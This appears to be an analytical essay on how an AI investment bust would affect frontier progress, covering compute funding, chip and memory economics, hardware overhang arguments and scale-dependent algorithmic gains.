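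The specialised design of AI data centres would help keep their chips available for AI research after a bust. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, Shane Greenstein, a business professor at Harvard, says a data centre full of AI chips is "not good for much else". He meant this as bad news for investors, but it also means that few other industries, except perhaps cryptocurrency mining, would compete with AI researchers for the chips.

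### Who would keep paying

Most of the spending comes from companies that were rich before the boom. Greenstein recalls that the big technology firms used to hold large cash reserves they would not spend. But ICICI's researchers expect capital expenditure to take 90% of the five giants' operating cash in 2026, up from a little over a third between 2018 and 2021. Todd has become less sure that investment would survive a share crash, because the companies' spending is much higher relative to their revenue than when he first wrote about one, and more of it seems to be funded by debt.

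Still, they could spend a great deal without borrowing. In the latest quarter the five together spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS. Microsoft had $18.6 billion to spare, so the other four had a combined shortfall of about $50 billion. If each had been limited to its own operating cash, the five would have spent about $180 billion, which is still 70% more than a year earlier. This estimate leaves out dividends and debts that come due, and the cuts would have differed widely among the companies. Amazon would have had to cut its capital expenditure by 44%. But the estimate suggests that a credit squeeze alone could not cause a bust among the giants. A bust would require their managers to decide that AI was no longer worth the money, or their other businesses to shrink badly.

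Meta's share structure gives Mark Zuckerberg the final say on whether to keep spending, so he could continue through a crash that would force another chief executive to stop.

The United States or China could also fund a frontier project directly if private money ran out and officials considered the technology vital. American politicians would have to do so despite public hostility to data centres, and while many voters were losing money on shares in the companies involved.

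Transformer suggests that after a crash, wealthy companies with strong convictions could buy computing "at cents on the dollar" and perhaps speed up their own research. They could also hire researchers from failed competitors and take over half-finished data centres. According to Mills, the consultancy Gartner already predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will no longer operate independently by 2030.

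For frontier training, the number of chips one laboratory controls matters more than the total number. Suppose three laboratories have 100,000 chips each. Two fail, and the survivor buys half of their chips while the rest go to other uses. The laboratories' combined total has fallen from 300,000 chips to 200,000, but the largest possible training run has doubled. This assumes the survivor can make chips in different places work together on one model, which is harder than buying them. A bust that left fewer laboratories could therefore make the next frontier model bigger.

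### What could cut training sooner

All of this depends on how long the chips last. British railway lines and the ducts that carry fibre-optic cable stayed useful for decades after earlier manias, but AI data centres have a working life of perhaps only three to five years, according to Transformer. Companies are also spending a larger share of their money on the parts that age fastest. About 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure now goes on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026). In the invented example, a working life one year shorter left the fleet at 34% of its old size by the third year, instead of 85%.

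Location may be a further weakness. Developers often build training centres where land and power are cheap, far from customers, and Greenstein thinks this limits what else the centres could be used for. A reader of the Transformer article disagreed, arguing that hardly anyone would notice the extra delay, except perhaps in live translation or speech. The reader noted that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to go from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT takes about 530 milliseconds to begin its answer. If the reader is right, a laboratory that could no longer afford to train new models could earn money by using its remote chips to serve customers.

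That would keep the chips busy, but it would still reduce training. A laboratory short of cash has reason to cut training first, because serving customers brings in revenue now, while a new model would bring it in later, if at all. Frontier training could then fall within months of a funding crisis, well before the number of chips fell and even while cloud companies were still receiving chips they had already ordered. This looks like the quickest way a bust could interrupt AI progress.

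OpenAI is the clearest example of the danger. It has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade and has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Hindustan Times. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, those commitments come to about $188 billion a year. If OpenAI spent all of its present $50 billion of revenue on computing, it would still be about $138 billion short each year, and its balance sheet would not cover one year's shortfall. OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, according to Freedom Bunker, which would reduce the gap to about $83 billion, but it would still need investors.

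Its rival Anthropic needs them less. Mills reports that it had positive free cash flow in the third quarter, and it raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, during the sell-off. A few months of stock market turmoil would not be enough to stop both companies.

### How long a delay?

Published views about the delay differ widely, partly because people have different busts in mind.

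Around the end of 2025, one forecaster expected that, if all went well, the leading models of about 2031 would use 200 to 400 times as much training computing as the best models then in use. The forecaster thought a burst bubble might lower that by up to a factor of three, because some companies, probably including Google, would survive and take over the researchers and nearly finished sites of those that failed. A company with revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion a year could pay for training on the necessary scale by 2030.

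Growth of 200- to 400-fold over five years is about threefold a year, so a threefold loss would mean a delay of roughly one year. The delay could be longer if the loss came near the end of the period, when the same forecaster expected much slower growth. The revenue condition looked cautious when OpenAI was taking in about $20 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue is now within the required range, and Anthropic's is higher. The estimate assumes that customers keep paying during a bust, but many might not.

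Other forecasters go further and expect a financial crisis to have at most a modest effect on when dangerously capable AI arrives. Sceptics doubt this, given how the laboratories work today. If progress depends on raising enormous sums for data centres and specialist staff, a crisis that frightens investors ought to slow it a good deal. *if an ai financial bubble popped how much would that change*, a forum post, agrees with the sceptics in the extreme case of a complete burst. Easy money might disappear, and lack of funds would become the obstacle to training new models. According to the post, even people who thought human-level AI was imminent would then have to change their forecasts significantly, especially if they expected to reach it simply by scaling up present methods.

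Todd agrees that progress would slow a lot if investment in computing fell significantly and stayed down. Transformer, which interviewed historians and economists, apparently in autumn 2025, concludes that a crash would probably delay AGI overall, because most investors judge AI by its returns and would leave even if a few believers stayed. It also complains that almost no existing AI forecasts allow for a slowdown in investment.

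These views conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on who stops paying. If investors abandon the weaker laboratories and neoclouds while Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft keep spending, a threefold loss of computing is a reasonable upper guess, and the delay would be about a year. The credit squeeze of autumn 2026 suggested a bust of this kind. If those three companies also stopped spending, their hardware would wear out within a few years and the delay could last as long as the bust.

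A large jump after a bust would probably require the giant companies to give up on AI, since otherwise someone would keep using better chips and methods as they appeared. Companies that rich would most likely stop because customers had found AI not worth paying for. AI would then probably still be far from doing most human work, so the jump would have to be larger to reach that point.

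## Whether chips would keep getting cheaper without the boom

The argument that an AI bust could lead to a later jump in capability depends on chips continuing to improve after their biggest customers stop buying them. Nvidia got 93% of its revenue from data centres in the quarter that ended in October 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026), so it isn't obvious who else would pay for the improvement.

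### How fast price-performance improves

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). At 49% a year, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. To calculate the rate, Epoch added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter, across 24 models, and divided it by what buyers paid.

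This average moves in steps because buyers switch from one generation of chips to the next. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. It could therefore double during a short bust or hardly improve, depending on when the bust began.

Chip performance per dollar was probably improving at this pace before the boom. Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, gives about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016. That is also about 49% a year over nine years, though a comparison of two chips is weak evidence.

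Epoch measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same, although a developer whose model tolerates the shorter numbers would benefit. The measure also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, but real speeds depend heavily on memory and networking. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives 49%, but the sales data behind that figure end in 2025, before most of the recent rise in memory prices.

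### Where the improvement came from

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, reports in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) that individual Nvidia chips became about 5,000 times faster at running AI models over 12 years, roughly doubling in speed every year.

| Source of the gain | Factor per chip |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (from 32 bits down to 4) | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 |
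| Smaller transistors | 3 |
| Skipping some of the arithmetic ("sparsity") | 2 |
| Larger chips | 2 |

The factors multiply to 4,800. Complex instructions help because a chip spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction. By Dally's figures, this overhead used 20 times as much energy as a simple multiply-and-add, but only about a fifth as much as a newer instruction that handles a block of arithmetic at once.

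Smaller transistors account for only about 13% of Dally's total, counting in orders of magnitude. This helps the bust argument, since a new number format or instruction costs far less to develop than a new generation of factories. But Dally's factors are per chip, and some are smaller or disappear when measured per dollar. A chip with twice as much silicon, for example, also costs more to make. Under Epoch's measure, the factor of 32 from shorter numbers would be only 4, because the numbers became eight times shorter.

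The cheapest source of gains, using shorter numbers in calculations, is also running out. Chip designers have already gone from 32 bits to 4 and can halve the length only twice more. Dally still expected roughly another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement. After that, progress would have to rely more on transistors, memory and the links between chips, all of which need expensive factories or specialised products.

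### Who pays for transistors and chip design

TSMC makes the most advanced transistors, and spending on AI increasingly funds them. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, supplied 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 57% a year earlier, while smartphones' share fell from 30% to 21%, according to Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*. Total revenue for the quarter rose 41% from a year earlier to $46.7 billion, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports. These figures imply that high-performance computing accounted for more than 90% of the growth.

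Yet TSMC could lose much of this business and still be a large company. If half of its high-performance computing revenue disappeared, it would take in about $31 billion a quarter, only 7% less than a year earlier, when it was already developing its 2-nanometre process. That process is now in production and accounted for 8% of sales in the third quarter, so buyers would get at least this generation of transistors even if a bust began tomorrow.

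New factories are more exposed to a bust. TSMC plans capital expenditure of $60–64 billion in 2026 and expects spending to keep rising with customer demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It is trying to build and equip about 20 factories at once, up from four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. In a bust, TSMC would presumably delay many of them. That would reduce the number of chips made, but each new generation of chips could still be better than the last.

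Chip design depends more on AI spending than transistor development does, but it costs little compared with Nvidia's profits. In its latest quarter, Nvidia had a gross profit of about $87 billion and a net income of $65 billion. Research, other operating costs and tax together took about $21 billion, net of any investment income. If sales fell 60% and the gross margin fell from 75% to 50%, Nvidia would still have a gross profit of about $23 billion, enough to cover those costs.

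Nvidia's purchase commitments could hurt its research budget. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, including $203 billion in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. Its production costs were about $29 billion in the latest quarter, an annual rate of $117 billion. If customers left, Nvidia would owe money for far more memory and manufacturing than it could use. It might try to get out of the contracts, or it might build the chips anyway and sell them at whatever price it could get.

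### Memory, the part most tied to AI

Modern AI chips surround their processors with high-bandwidth memory, which keeps the processors supplied with data. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The processors, made by TSMC, accounted for only about 13%. The price of AI computing now depends heavily on three memory makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

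In the third quarter of 2026, makers of DRAM, the main type of working memory, earned 369% more revenue than a year earlier from selling about 4% more memory, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). Ordinary DRAM that once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit now costs about $2, and the newest high-bandwidth memory is heading towards $4. At $4 per gigabit, the 288 gigabytes on one of Nvidia's latest Rubin chips would cost about $9,200, more than the $6,400 that Epoch estimated for making a whole B200, a chip from the previous generation.

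The boom is currently making memory, one component of AI chips, more expensive, and a bust would probably reverse this. Jim Handy, a semiconductor analyst, expects memory prices to collapse when the big buyers slow their spending, and eventually to fall to their 2024 levels. He says in The Korea Times' *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (2026) that memory makers' gross margins could drop from above 80% to near zero in about two quarters.

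Memory makers disagree. SK hynix (2026) expects shortages to last through 2030 and has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements. These agreements may not protect it much, because if prices plunged, customers might save money by cancelling and paying the penalty (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts*, 2026). The same article reports that BNP Paribas expects supply to come close to matching demand by mid-2027, a year earlier than the bank had thought, so prices could start to fall without an AI bust.

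Cheap memory would help AI developers at first but hurt them later. SK hynix planned to spend at least 45 trillion won on new equipment and plants in 2026, up 50% in a year, according to The Business Times' *Record profits, big deals*. The company plans to double its capacity within five years. A professor quoted in tportal's *U ovu industriju ulažu se bilijuni, ali svi strahuju od istog scenarija* warns that a fall in AI demand could leave the market oversupplied by 2028 or 2029. Memory makers with margins near zero would then have little money or reason to expand.

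Memory makers would also have reason to turn away from AI memory. *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026) reports that making one bit of high-bandwidth memory uses capacity that could make about three ordinary bits. Phone and computer shipments have fallen about 20% during the shortage, so ordinary memory would have plenty of buyers. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker with deep state backing, might be an exception. Gray (2026), in *Korea's Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion*, sees it as a likely source of more production and lower prices. A state that wanted its own AI industry might keep paying for new memory plants through a bust, though the most advanced memory is hard to make at scale.

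Like high-bandwidth memory, fast networking depends on AI demand, because only very large AI systems need thousands of chips to work almost as one. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* explains, in its account of another of Dally's talks, that faster links multiply the gains from each chip. Those links matter much more for a frontier training run than for a games console. If AI customers vanished, chip companies could more easily justify improving processors than improving the links between 100,000 of them.

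### Cheaper chips without better technology

Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. At a 75% gross margin, a chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100. If weak demand pushed the margin down to 50%, the same chip would sell for $50, and a dollar would buy twice as much computation without any technical progress. If the margin fell to zero, the price would fall to $25 and computation per dollar would double again, but there would be no further gain from shrinking margins.

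Nvidia's actual margins are high enough to allow a fall like this. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the gross margin on that chip at about 80%, which implies a price of about $32,000. At a 50% margin it would sell for $12,800, and a dollar would buy 2.5 times as much computation. That equals about 2.3 years of progress at the measured rate. If the $2,900 of memory in each chip also halved in price, the chip would sell for $9,900, and a dollar would buy about 3.2 times as much computation as it does at $32,000. Second-hand chips from failed cloud companies could push prices down further.

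Google and Amazon would gain less from lower Nvidia margins. They design their own chips and pay manufacturers a price close to cost, so they already avoid most of Nvidia's margin. In Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys about 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300, although this compares Google's cost with Nvidia's selling price. The laboratories that buy from Nvidia would benefit most from lower margins, but they would also be the most likely to run out of money in a bust.

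Lower margins are also unlikely to produce a later jump, because margins would probably recover along with investment. If many developers returned at once with new funding, Nvidia and the memory makers could raise prices again, as memory makers did in 2026 when spending rose faster than factories could increase output. Handy says memory output follows projections made two years earlier. Only a developer that bought chips before the others returned could benefit from the lower prices.

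### The dispute over overhang and demand

Robert Mushkatblat's *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) challenges the assumption that hardware would keep improving during a deliberate pause in large training runs. Some people opposed a pause because they feared that capability would rebound afterwards and leave less time to study increasingly powerful systems. Mushkatblat replied that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that drives AI progress, so chip companies would spend less on research and new production, and fewer people would enter the field.

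He also argued that many of these steps have to happen in sequence, so developers might need almost as long to work through an overhang after the pause as they would have without the pause. He would be less surprised by a sharp rise if a pause held back only one input while the others advanced at full speed. He pointed to the chip shortage of 2023 and expected that if manufacturers had been too cautious to meet demand in a boom, they would be even more cautious after losing their largest customers.

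One reader disagreed, supposing that Nvidia would release three more generations of graphics cards during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last. By the end, a fixed budget would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computation, and algorithms would have improved too. The reader also argued that demand for hardware didn't come only from a few AI laboratories, because Nvidia also sold cards for video games and customers would keep using existing AI models. In the reader's view, the shortage came partly from limits on how fast anyone can build factories and partly from Nvidia's near-monopoly, which let it restrict supply to raise profits.

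The 64-fold figure is far too high. At Epoch's measured rate, price-performance would rise only 3.3-fold in three years, and a 64-fold improvement would take more than ten years. The fourfold gain came from comparing two graphics cards running AI models, so it is weak evidence of how much training compute a dollar buys.

The reply about video games is also less convincing now, because data centres supply 93% of Nvidia's revenue and everything else brought in about $8 billion in the latest quarter. A bust could also be harsher than the pause Mushkatblat had in mind, because customers might stop paying for existing models as well. His main point, that chip companies plan around expected demand, is stronger now than when he made it.

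The shortage is weaker evidence for his view. Manufacturers had built too little capacity, which limited how many chips developers could buy, but Nvidia was still designing better chips, and Blackwell later produced the fastest gains in Epoch's series. Manufacturers are also less cautious now. TSMC is building 20 factories at once and memory makers are expanding at record speed, so a bust in the next few years would probably begin with too many chips and falling prices.

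Another commenter thought existing commitments would delay cuts in hardware research by a few years. That seems right for designs already close to production, though a company short of cash could cancel projects further from production. The slowdown in chip progress would therefore depend mostly on how long the bust lasts.

### A two-year bust and a six-year bust

Most of the improvement in chip price-performance would probably still happen during a two-year bust. TSMC is producing chips on its 2-nanometre process, and Nvidia sold nearly $20 billion of its Vera Rubin systems in their first quarter of shipments. Chip companies have already paid for much of the work on the next designs. If price-performance kept growing at 49% a year, a dollar would buy about 2.2 times as much computing power after two years. Epoch's confidence interval gives a range of 1.8 to 2.8. Developers with cash could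 get even more for their money while the glut lasted, because sellers' margins would be depressed and memory would be cheap.

Six years at the full rate would give an 11-fold improvement, but this is too much to expect, because by the third year chip companies would be designing for a smaller market. Sales of phones, ordinary computers and whatever AI business remained would still fund better transistors and more efficient processors. Progress would probably slow most in high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and networking, which have far fewer customers outside AI.

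If price-performance improved by 49% a year for two years and then at half that pace, in orders of magnitude, for four, it would rise about fivefold over the six years. If progress stopped after the second year, the gain would stay at 2.2-fold, but this seems too pessimistic because phone makers would still want better processors. Fivefold is a reasonable guess for a long bust. Developers might not be able to use all of that gain immediately, because memory makers that had not expanded for years would need about two more years to make enough memory for them.

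## Whether algorithms would keep improving on smaller budgets

A bust would reduce the number of experiments researchers could run, because they test ideas by training models, which takes chips. It would also leave them without larger models to apply the results to, and many of their best ideas have helped mainly in very large models. Algorithmic efficiency might still suffer less than the other parts of effective compute, since improving an algorithm doesn't require building a factory.

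### How fast algorithms improve

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who used language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates: a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other researchers' estimate of about threefold, based on the falling prices of open models.

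Other estimates are much higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The top of that range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. The researcher selected models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached some level of capability with less training computation than any earlier model. A line fitted through these models showed training computation falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

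The lines depend on which models they include. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the researcher accepted that xAI's Grok 3 was an outlier and that leaving out proprietary models with unknown training budgets was a weakness. But the researcher expected these omissions to make the estimate too low, if anything, and found steep declines at capability levels that didn't involve the suspect models.

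Even if the 16–60 figure is right, it measures how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an old capability falls. Suppose one developer uses 1,000 units of computation to reach some level of capability, and a year later another reaches it with 50. That is twentyfold progress in catching up, but it doesn't follow that the second developer could use 1,000 units to build a model that would have taken the first one 20,000. The first developer may have been wasteful, and the second may have trained on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Developers can't use distillation to go beyond the strongest existing model. In a bust, they could keep reproducing the boom's best models with less computation, but a later jump depends on how much better the next frontier model could be.

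The lowest recent estimate may be the most relevant to a bust. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when dataset and model size stay fixed. Over two years that compounds to 2.6-fold, compared with ninefold at Ho's rate.

### Gains that depend on scale

Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computation the old method needs to match it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) distinguishes compute-independent methods, which give a similar gain at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help a lot in large models but give little or no gain, or even do harm, in small ones.

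From published results, the researchers estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. They classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods they studied gave much smaller gains. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which mark the position of each word, each gave a gain of about 1.7 times.

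They then trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at two sizes for 50,000 steps per run. They counted how many steps a modified model needed to match the plain model's final performance. If it never did, they counted how many steps the plain model needed to match the modified one's.

| Change to the plain model | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
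|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus faster use of chip memory | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods reduce the memory or work needed to relate words to one another. Both went from harmful to nearly neutral as the model grew, as expected of compute-dependent methods. But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank. The larger models using the last two methods also finished with lower error than the plain one, which is hard to reconcile with those methods having gains below 1. These results come from two tiny models, so they can't settle much.

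Josephson, who worked on the study, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far. That seems high even on the team's own estimates. The gains from the published results multiply to between about 670 and 3,850 times for the compute-dependent methods and 2.8 times for the others, so the compute-dependent share is 86% to 89% when measured in orders of magnitude.

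In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) got almost the same share from better experiments. They tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold total gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer, one at a time and together. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even including published estimates for the methods they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

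They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at many sizes. Part of a language model's error is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. By their fitted curves, ten times as much computation removed about 19% of the avoidable error for transformers but only 14% for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The advantage was about 8-fold at an easy performance target, 29-fold at a harder one, and 352-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023.

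A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data produced a second scale-dependent gain, of 3.7-fold. The remaining methods brought the total gain to 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent gains account for 88% of that total, measured in orders of magnitude.

The total is very uncertain because the largest transformer trained in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, and the same change moves it much further under another method of extrapolation. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress. But the experiments leave out improvements in data and everything since 2023, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent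 Algorithms* argues that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model that hardly ever succeeds has little to learn from, but it calls the evidence inconclusive.

Because algorithmic gains depend on scale, past rates of progress are also a poor guide to a bust. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models seems to improve its algorithms by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. The 63% rate comes entirely from making the models bigger. Using an earlier version of the paper, Forethought estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 (doubling about every 7 months), but would have risen only 155-fold (doubling about every 13 months) if the scale had stayed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the smaller gain came from the transformer.

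If training runs stopped growing in a bust, the part of algorithmic progress that depends on scale would stop too, even if researchers had as many ideas as before. But much of it could return when funding recovered. In Forethought's example, a method that gives a threefold gain at today's scale might give a hundredfold gain in a much larger model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute, and further improvements have no effect until compute catches up. Scale-dependence therefore reduces the gains researchers can use during a bust but may increase the algorithmic overhang.

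### Whether small experiments can find large-scale methods

Gundlach and colleagues warn that limited computing makes scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as harder to use, because such methods may appear to help little, or even do harm, in a small test. A small test can also make a method look too good. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps small models but becomes counterproductive with enough computation, so a laboratory that spent a bust perfecting small models might collect some methods that would fail in a large one.

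There is good evidence, though, that discovering new algorithms has taken little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It estimates the computation and hardware behind each innovation's original paper. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed to use more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

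These estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later work needed to show that a method holds up in large models. The requirements are also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. But a large laboratory would probably still have far more than that left over from the boom.

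Josephson reports a related objection from Tom Davidson that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at the leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. His reply defends the value of computing, but it also implies that useful experiments could continue in a bust, because any laboratory that survives could afford hundreds of chips.

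Researchers would probably keep finding promising methods during a bust but be unable to confirm that they work at the largest scale. When money returned, developers would need to test a long list of candidates in progressively larger models, and some would fail. Testing would take time, so the gains would arrive less suddenly than if developers already knew which methods worked.

### A model in which computing sets the pace

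Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a formal reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow along with growth in computing. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

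In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute (training computation C times algorithmic efficiency A):

Y = F(A × C)

Efficiency improves through experiments. If E is the computation spent on experiments, then

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments speed up progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The numbers λ and β set the strength of these two effects. For A to keep growing at a steady rate, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so in the long run

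growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The time horizon and the computing used for research and development both grew at roughly constant rates over the period. Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that the percentage increase in time horizon produced by a given percentage increase in effective compute is always the same. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of total computing, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

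The paper's appendix roughly estimates that λ/β is 0.95 and that the time horizon rises with effective compute to the power 0.454. With these values, if a laboratory's computing grows tenfold, its algorithms eventually become about 8.9 times as efficient, so its effective compute grows 89-fold and the time horizon becomes about 7.7 times as long. Nearly half of that gain comes from better algorithms, which were themselves a result of the added computing.

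To check the inferred relationship, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stayed the same. Time horizon rose with training computation at a similar rate in both families. After they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its training data, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within each group of results. The sample had only 30 points, and the researchers call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

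They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its computing grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. A time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The dates depend on a trend that ended in 2025, so the length of the delay is more informative than the dates. These projections involve only a slowdown in growth, whereas in a bust computing might not grow at all.

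The biggest assumption is that experimental computing is the only input to algorithmic progress. In a version that also includes researchers, halving the growth of computing cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping the growth of computing altogether would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 90%, even if the laboratory kept hiring as fast as in the boom. Whitfill and colleagues also rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

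History can't easily show whether algorithms would keep improving on smaller budgets, because computing power, staff and the stock of published ideas all grew together. Several theories of what drove past progress therefore fit the same smooth trend.

### Two years and six years with fewer experiments

If computing stopped growing, researchers would still make discoveries with the computation they had, but progress would gradually slow. This is consistent with the long-run formula. The table applies the second equation to this case, assuming that efficiency was rising threefold a year when the bust began and that β is 1, which makes λ 0.95. The second row uses the previous section's guess that chips improve 2.2-fold over two years and fivefold over six.

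| Computing available for experiments | Gain in efficiency after two years | Gain after six years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as fast as in the boom | 9× | 729× |
| Steady budget, spent on improving chips | 4.3× | 18× |
| Fixed amount of computation | 3.2× | 7.6× |
| Falls by half at the start | 2.1× | 4.4× |
| Falls by 80% at the start | 1.5× | 2.4× |

The first row assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year whatever happens to budgets. Over six years, that gives a gain at least 40 times as large as in any other row. The lower rows are rough, since nobody has measured β well. With a fixed amount of computation, the six-year gain would be 18-fold if β were 0.5 and 3.8-fold if it were 2. But Gundlach's separate estimate of 1.6-fold a year gives 17-fold over six years, which is close to the second row. Algorithms would therefore probably keep improving, but by far less than a simple extrapolation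 suggests.

Which row of the table applies depends on what laboratories cut. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, citing an analysis which found that most of it went to experiments in 2024. If those shares are typical, a laboratory that gave up its big training runs and used the chips for experiments would have only about 11% more computing for experiments. Giving up those runs would also save little money. To save a lot, the laboratory would have to cut experiments, which would move it towards the bottom of the table. The bust argument depends on laboratories stopping big training runs while continuing research, but financial pressure might lead them to cut mostly research.

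### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

In debates over legal caps on training, some people have argued that laboratories with fast-growing budgets focus on using the next batch of chips and neglect riskier ideas that could make training much more efficient. If the chips stopped coming, they argue, researchers would turn to those ideas, and some of the methods they found would also work in large models once computing became plentiful again. A small budget should be enough to test a method that makes training vastly cheaper.

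Critics reply that laboratories have a strong incentive to look for efficiency gains even without a shortage, because a tenfold gain is worth about as much as a tenfold increase in the training budget. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find small gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes find twofold ones and occasionally find tenfold ones. Supporters of the scarcity argument can answer that a company in a race prefers a reliable 20% gain now to a small chance of a 100-fold gain. They point out that researchers moved step by step to numbers with fewer bits, although small experiments could have tested much shorter ones earlier. But the chips of the time didn't support these shorter numbers, which explains at least part of the delay.

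Barnett also thinks scarcity could change what researchers look for. They would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and favour methods that suit small models. These changes would make research cheaper, but those methods are the least likely to matter when large training runs resume.

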